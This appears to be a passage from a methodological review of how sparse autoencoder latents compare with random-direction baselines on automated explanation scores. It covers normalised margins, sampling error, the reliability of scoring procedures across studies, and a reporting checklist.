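A margin of 0.20 covers more of the useful range under some scoring rules than others. In simulation, a useless explanation scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, so 0.20 is a fifth of the range. In balanced detection and fuzzing, a useless explanation scores 0.50, so the same margin is two fifths. In *SAEBench*'s 14-passage test, a useless explanation can score 0.71 for a rare latent, so a margin of 0.20 would be more than two thirds of the remaining 0.29.

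Equal increases in a correlation also represent unequal improvements. Raising a simulation score from 0.10 to 0.30 increases the share of variance explained from 1% to 9%, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the share from 49% to 81%. Finally, Paulo and colleagues report medians, as do Bricken and colleagues, while Korznikov and colleagues report means.

A normalised margin removes some of these differences by dividing the raw margin by the room left above the random baseline:

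$$\text{normalised margin} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{units}} - \bar S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\max} - \bar S_{\text{random}}}$$

It is 0 if the units score the same as the random baseline and 1 if they reach the maximum. For 0.90 against 0.87,

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} = \frac{0.03}{0.13} \approx 0.23$$

These scores are accuracies, so the scorer misclassifies 13 passages in 100 with the baseline and 10 in 100 with the trained autoencoder. The trained autoencoder therefore reduces the error rate by about 23%.

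| Comparison | Raw margin | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, latents, fuzzing | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Paulo and colleagues, latents, detection | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Paulo and colleagues, neurons, fuzzing | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Paulo and colleagues, neurons, detection | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, abstract | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | 0.02 | 0.17 |
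| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | at least 0.11 | at least 0.52 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The entry for the frozen encoder is a bound, based on the highest mean its latents could have had (about 0.79). On the normalised scale, it agrees fairly well with Paulo and colleagues' result. In both studies, trained latents close roughly half the gap or more when the directions that activate the baseline's latents are random. The small margins come from a baseline whose encoder was trained.

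Normalising has two problems. Scorer errors may make a score of 1 unreachable. If the best possible score were 0.95, the abstract's figures would give 0.03/0.08, or 0.38. Normalising also exaggerates small differences near the maximum, so a score of 0.99 against a random baseline of 0.98 would count as closing half of the gap.

The margin can also be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen latent scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline unit, where 50% would mean no difference. This measure doesn't depend on a maximum score, and it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the quartiles that Paulo and colleagues report for fuzzing imply a probability of about 91%, while a gap of 0.03 between the means of two groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, implies about 56%.

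### How much of a gap could be chance

Researchers score a sample of latents, so the average depends partly on which latents they happen to draw. For two groups of *n* units with the same standard deviation σ, the 95% interval around the difference in means is approximately

$$\pm\, 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 200 latents per group and an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between group means is ±0.029. A gap of 0.03 is therefore barely detectable, and a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The interval for the normalised margin of 0.23 would extend from about 0.03 to 0.43.

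If the true gap were 0.03, a comparison of this size would detect a significant difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 390 latents per group, or about 880 if the true gap were 0.02.

The standard deviation is an assumption because Korznikov and colleagues don't report one for their explanation scores. The quartiles from Paulo and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 0.16 for the detection scores of trained latents. Scores averaging 0.90 have less room to vary, so the true value may be lower. If it were 0.10, the interval would shrink to ±0.02.

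These intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of latents. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start would produce different latents, with a different average score. Korznikov and colleagues trained three copies of each version for their other measures, but their explanation scores come from a single run. If the averages of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.01, the interval would widen from ±0.03 to ±0.04, and scoring more latents could not bring it below about ±0.03.

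Across three runs of the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder, the standard deviations of the other measures were 0.001 for the share of variance reconstructed, 0.026 for sparse probing and 0.049 for causal editing. The standard deviation of explanation scores could be anywhere in that range.

Korznikov and colleagues also used repeated runs to test whether the trained autoencoders did significantly better than the frozen ones. The trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in sparse probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. With only three runs per version, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions are equal. The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore too strong for these measures, and the same test is impossible for explanation scores.

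However, excluding dead latents hardly affects this comparison, because they made up 0.1% of latents in the fully trained autoencoder, 0.5% in the one with a frozen decoder and 1% in the one with a frozen encoder.

### How steady is one latent's score?

Even for a fixed latent, the score depends on choices in the scoring procedure. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect of several choices by changing one at a time:

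- the collection of text (the Pile, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw of activating passages, with five draws of ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases)
- the type of autoencoder (three types).

Each collection contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, did all the scoring. The study included simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a latent's strongest activations occur in passages that express the concept in its explanation.

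The table shows the intraclass correlations, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues consider values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
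| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

One latent got almost the same explanation in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations therefore don't guarantee similar scores.

Some of the low reliability under a new text collection may reflect real differences between the texts, because a latent that responds to legal language will behave differently on computer code. But the ten highest-scoring latents in simulation overlapped no more than chance would predict even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

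The text collection also determined which latents could receive a score. Of the latents sampled from Pythia-160M, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile but only 215 in Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages would have removed about half of the Apertus-8B latents, whereas almost all rectified random directions would pass.

These results are hard to apply directly to other studies, partly because the published simulation prompt asks for one number per passage, while van der Ben and colleagues describe the score as a correlation across tokens. If they used the prompt as printed, their simulation results come from a coarser test than the one Bills and colleagues introduced.

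The low intraclass correlations for fuzzing also have two possible explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the scorer responds more to surface wording than to meaning. The correlations may also be low because there were few real differences between latents. Fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.56, close to chance, and varied little from one latent to another.

The shares of variance for simulation on Pythia-160M are uncertain too. Van der Ben and colleagues report 59% for the draw of passages and less than 7% for the type of autoencoder in their text, but 50% and 2% in their table. The table's five shares add up to about 100% without including variation between latents, so they seem to measure the effect of each choice only relative to the other four.

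### How steady is an average?

A margin compares averages, not single latents. For Pythia-160M, the gap between the highest and lowest average was as follows when van der Ben and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Draw of passages | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
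| Wording | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Type of autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

These averages complicate the study's main conclusion, that choices in the procedure account for more variance than the type of autoencoder. Changing the autoencoder moved the average simulation score slightly more than changing the text did, and far more than changing the explainer. On Apertus-8B, average detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 across the three types of autoencoder but differed by less than 0.01 between draws.

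Strangely, the average simulation scores for the five draws rank in the same order on two unrelated models. They were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. One possible reason is that each draw took the same positions from every latent's list of 100 passages, and some sets of positions made a much harder test. If so, scores for random directions on the same draw might shift in the same way, and part of the shift would cancel in the margin.

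Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the average explanation score to be quite repeatable under a fixed procedure. The study, from May, audits the measures in *SAEBench*. Chanin ran each measure five times with different random seeds on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The explanation score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.004 across the five runs. The smallest difference that would be reliable between two single runs is then

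$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} = 2.78 \times 0.004 \times 1.41 \approx 0.016$$

Here *t* is the value from the *t* distribution for a 95% test when *s* comes from five runs.

By this standard, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would be reliable if Korznikov and colleagues had scored 1,000 latents per autoencoder, as *SAEBench* does, but they scored 200. If the noise comes mainly from sampling latents, it would be √5 times as large with 200, and the threshold would rise to about 0.035, close to the earlier estimate of ±0.03. A standard deviation of 0.004 for averages of 1,000 latents also implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 between single latents, close to the assumed 0.15.

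The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because scores for single latents can be very noisy while the average of a thousand barely changes. Chanin's threshold applies only if the autoencoder and the rest of the procedure stay the same, so it doesn't account for the effects of new text, a different scorer or another training run.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Variation between and within training runs was a larger obstacle. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each, and computed the measures at ten points during training. This separated differences between variants from differences between seeds and fluctuations within a run. Only seven of the 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and the explanation score was not one of them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

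Chanin also compared a second set of four autoencoders, which differed much more, at 28 points during training. The measures agreed moderately on how to rank these autoencoders (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all on how to rank the four similar variants (0.08). Comparing trained latents with plain random directions should be more like comparing the very different autoencoders, while comparing a fully trained autoencoder with one that has a soft-frozen decoder may be more like comparing the similar variants.

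A measure can also be repeatable without tracking the right thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Sparse probing scores tracked the recovery of those features fairly well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting certain latents makes a biased classifier less biased, had a correlation of −0.64 with recovery when 500 latents were deleted. Even the standard version, which deletes ten latents, ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

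On real activations, the same measure fell during training when computed by deleting 500 latents, so it scored autoencoders higher when they were still close to their random starting state. Comparing an autoencoder with its untrained version would have revealed this problem immediately. The test with known features could not include explanation scores, because artificial activations come with no text to explain. The validity of explanation scores has to be judged in other ways, including comparisons with random directions.

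### Do differences in procedure exceed the margins?

On Pythia-160M, changing the text collection shifted the average detection and fuzzing scores by 0.033 and 0.039. The margins that Paulo and colleagues found for latents, 0.20 and 0.21, are more than five times as large as these shifts. Their margins for neurons, 0.05 and 0.07, are less than twice as large. The margins that Korznikov and colleagues found, 0.02 and 0.03, are slightly smaller than the shifts.

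For simulation, the effects were 0.14 for the text and 0.65 for the draw. The 0.65 is larger than any margin printed in the table, but the simulation studies print no margins of their own. An average read from a chart in one of these studies can't be compared with a random-direction score from another study.

These shifts change the margin by their full amount only when latents and random directions are scored with different procedures. If both are scored on a new text collection that lowers the average for latents by 0.03 and the average for random directions by 0.01, the margin falls by only 0.02. Some of the change will usually remain, because random directions already score close to chance and have less room to fall. Neither of the two reliability studies scored random directions, so we don't know how much of each shift cancels.

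The estimates also come from a small model on which latents averaged only about 0.66 in detection, and the same scorer produced every score. Changing the scorer could have a larger effect than any of the choices in the table.

### What to report with a margin

Readers need six pieces of information to judge a margin over random directions, and two published lists cover some of them. Korznikov and colleagues include an appendix with a minimal protocol for testing new autoencoders, and van der Ben and colleagues give a checklist for reporting explanation scores in general.

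| What to state | Protocol for new autoencoders | Checklist for explanation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling scheme for random directions | Covariance sampling for frozen decoders, uniform for the other baselines | Not included |
| Match in activation frequency | Same training settings, but no match for each latent | Not included |
| Mix of test passages | Same measures for all versions, but no details required | Text collection, and how many activating passages and how they were chosen |
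| Distribution of scores as well as the mean | Not included | Not included, but asks for a measure of stability |
| Seeds | Several where feasible | Number of draws |
| Scorer model | Not included | Explainer only |

The protocol's main strength is that the candidate and its baselines share the same data and settings. The protocol is designed to test a whole autoencoder, so it doesn't include plain random directions. Researchers should report the margin over each of the three baselines, because readers given a single "random baseline" figure might not realize it came from a soft-frozen decoder.

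Researchers could also report how the score changes as a baseline becomes more random. Korznikov and colleagues did this for other measures by raising the minimum cosine similarity between a soft-frozen decoder direction and its starting value. When they raised it from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They did not repeat the explanation scoring with the higher minimum, so it is unclear how much the score of 0.88 depended on how far the decoder directions could move.

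The quartiles and the number of units describe the distribution well enough for readers to estimate the sampling error and see how far the two sets overlap. Repeated runs should vary the seeds for drawing random directions and test passages as well as for training the autoencoder.

Adding plain random directions to the protocol would take little extra compute, because they need scoring but no training. The five-draw experiment by van der Ben and colleagues on Pythia-160M took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. By comparison, three frozen baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours to train, since each autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.
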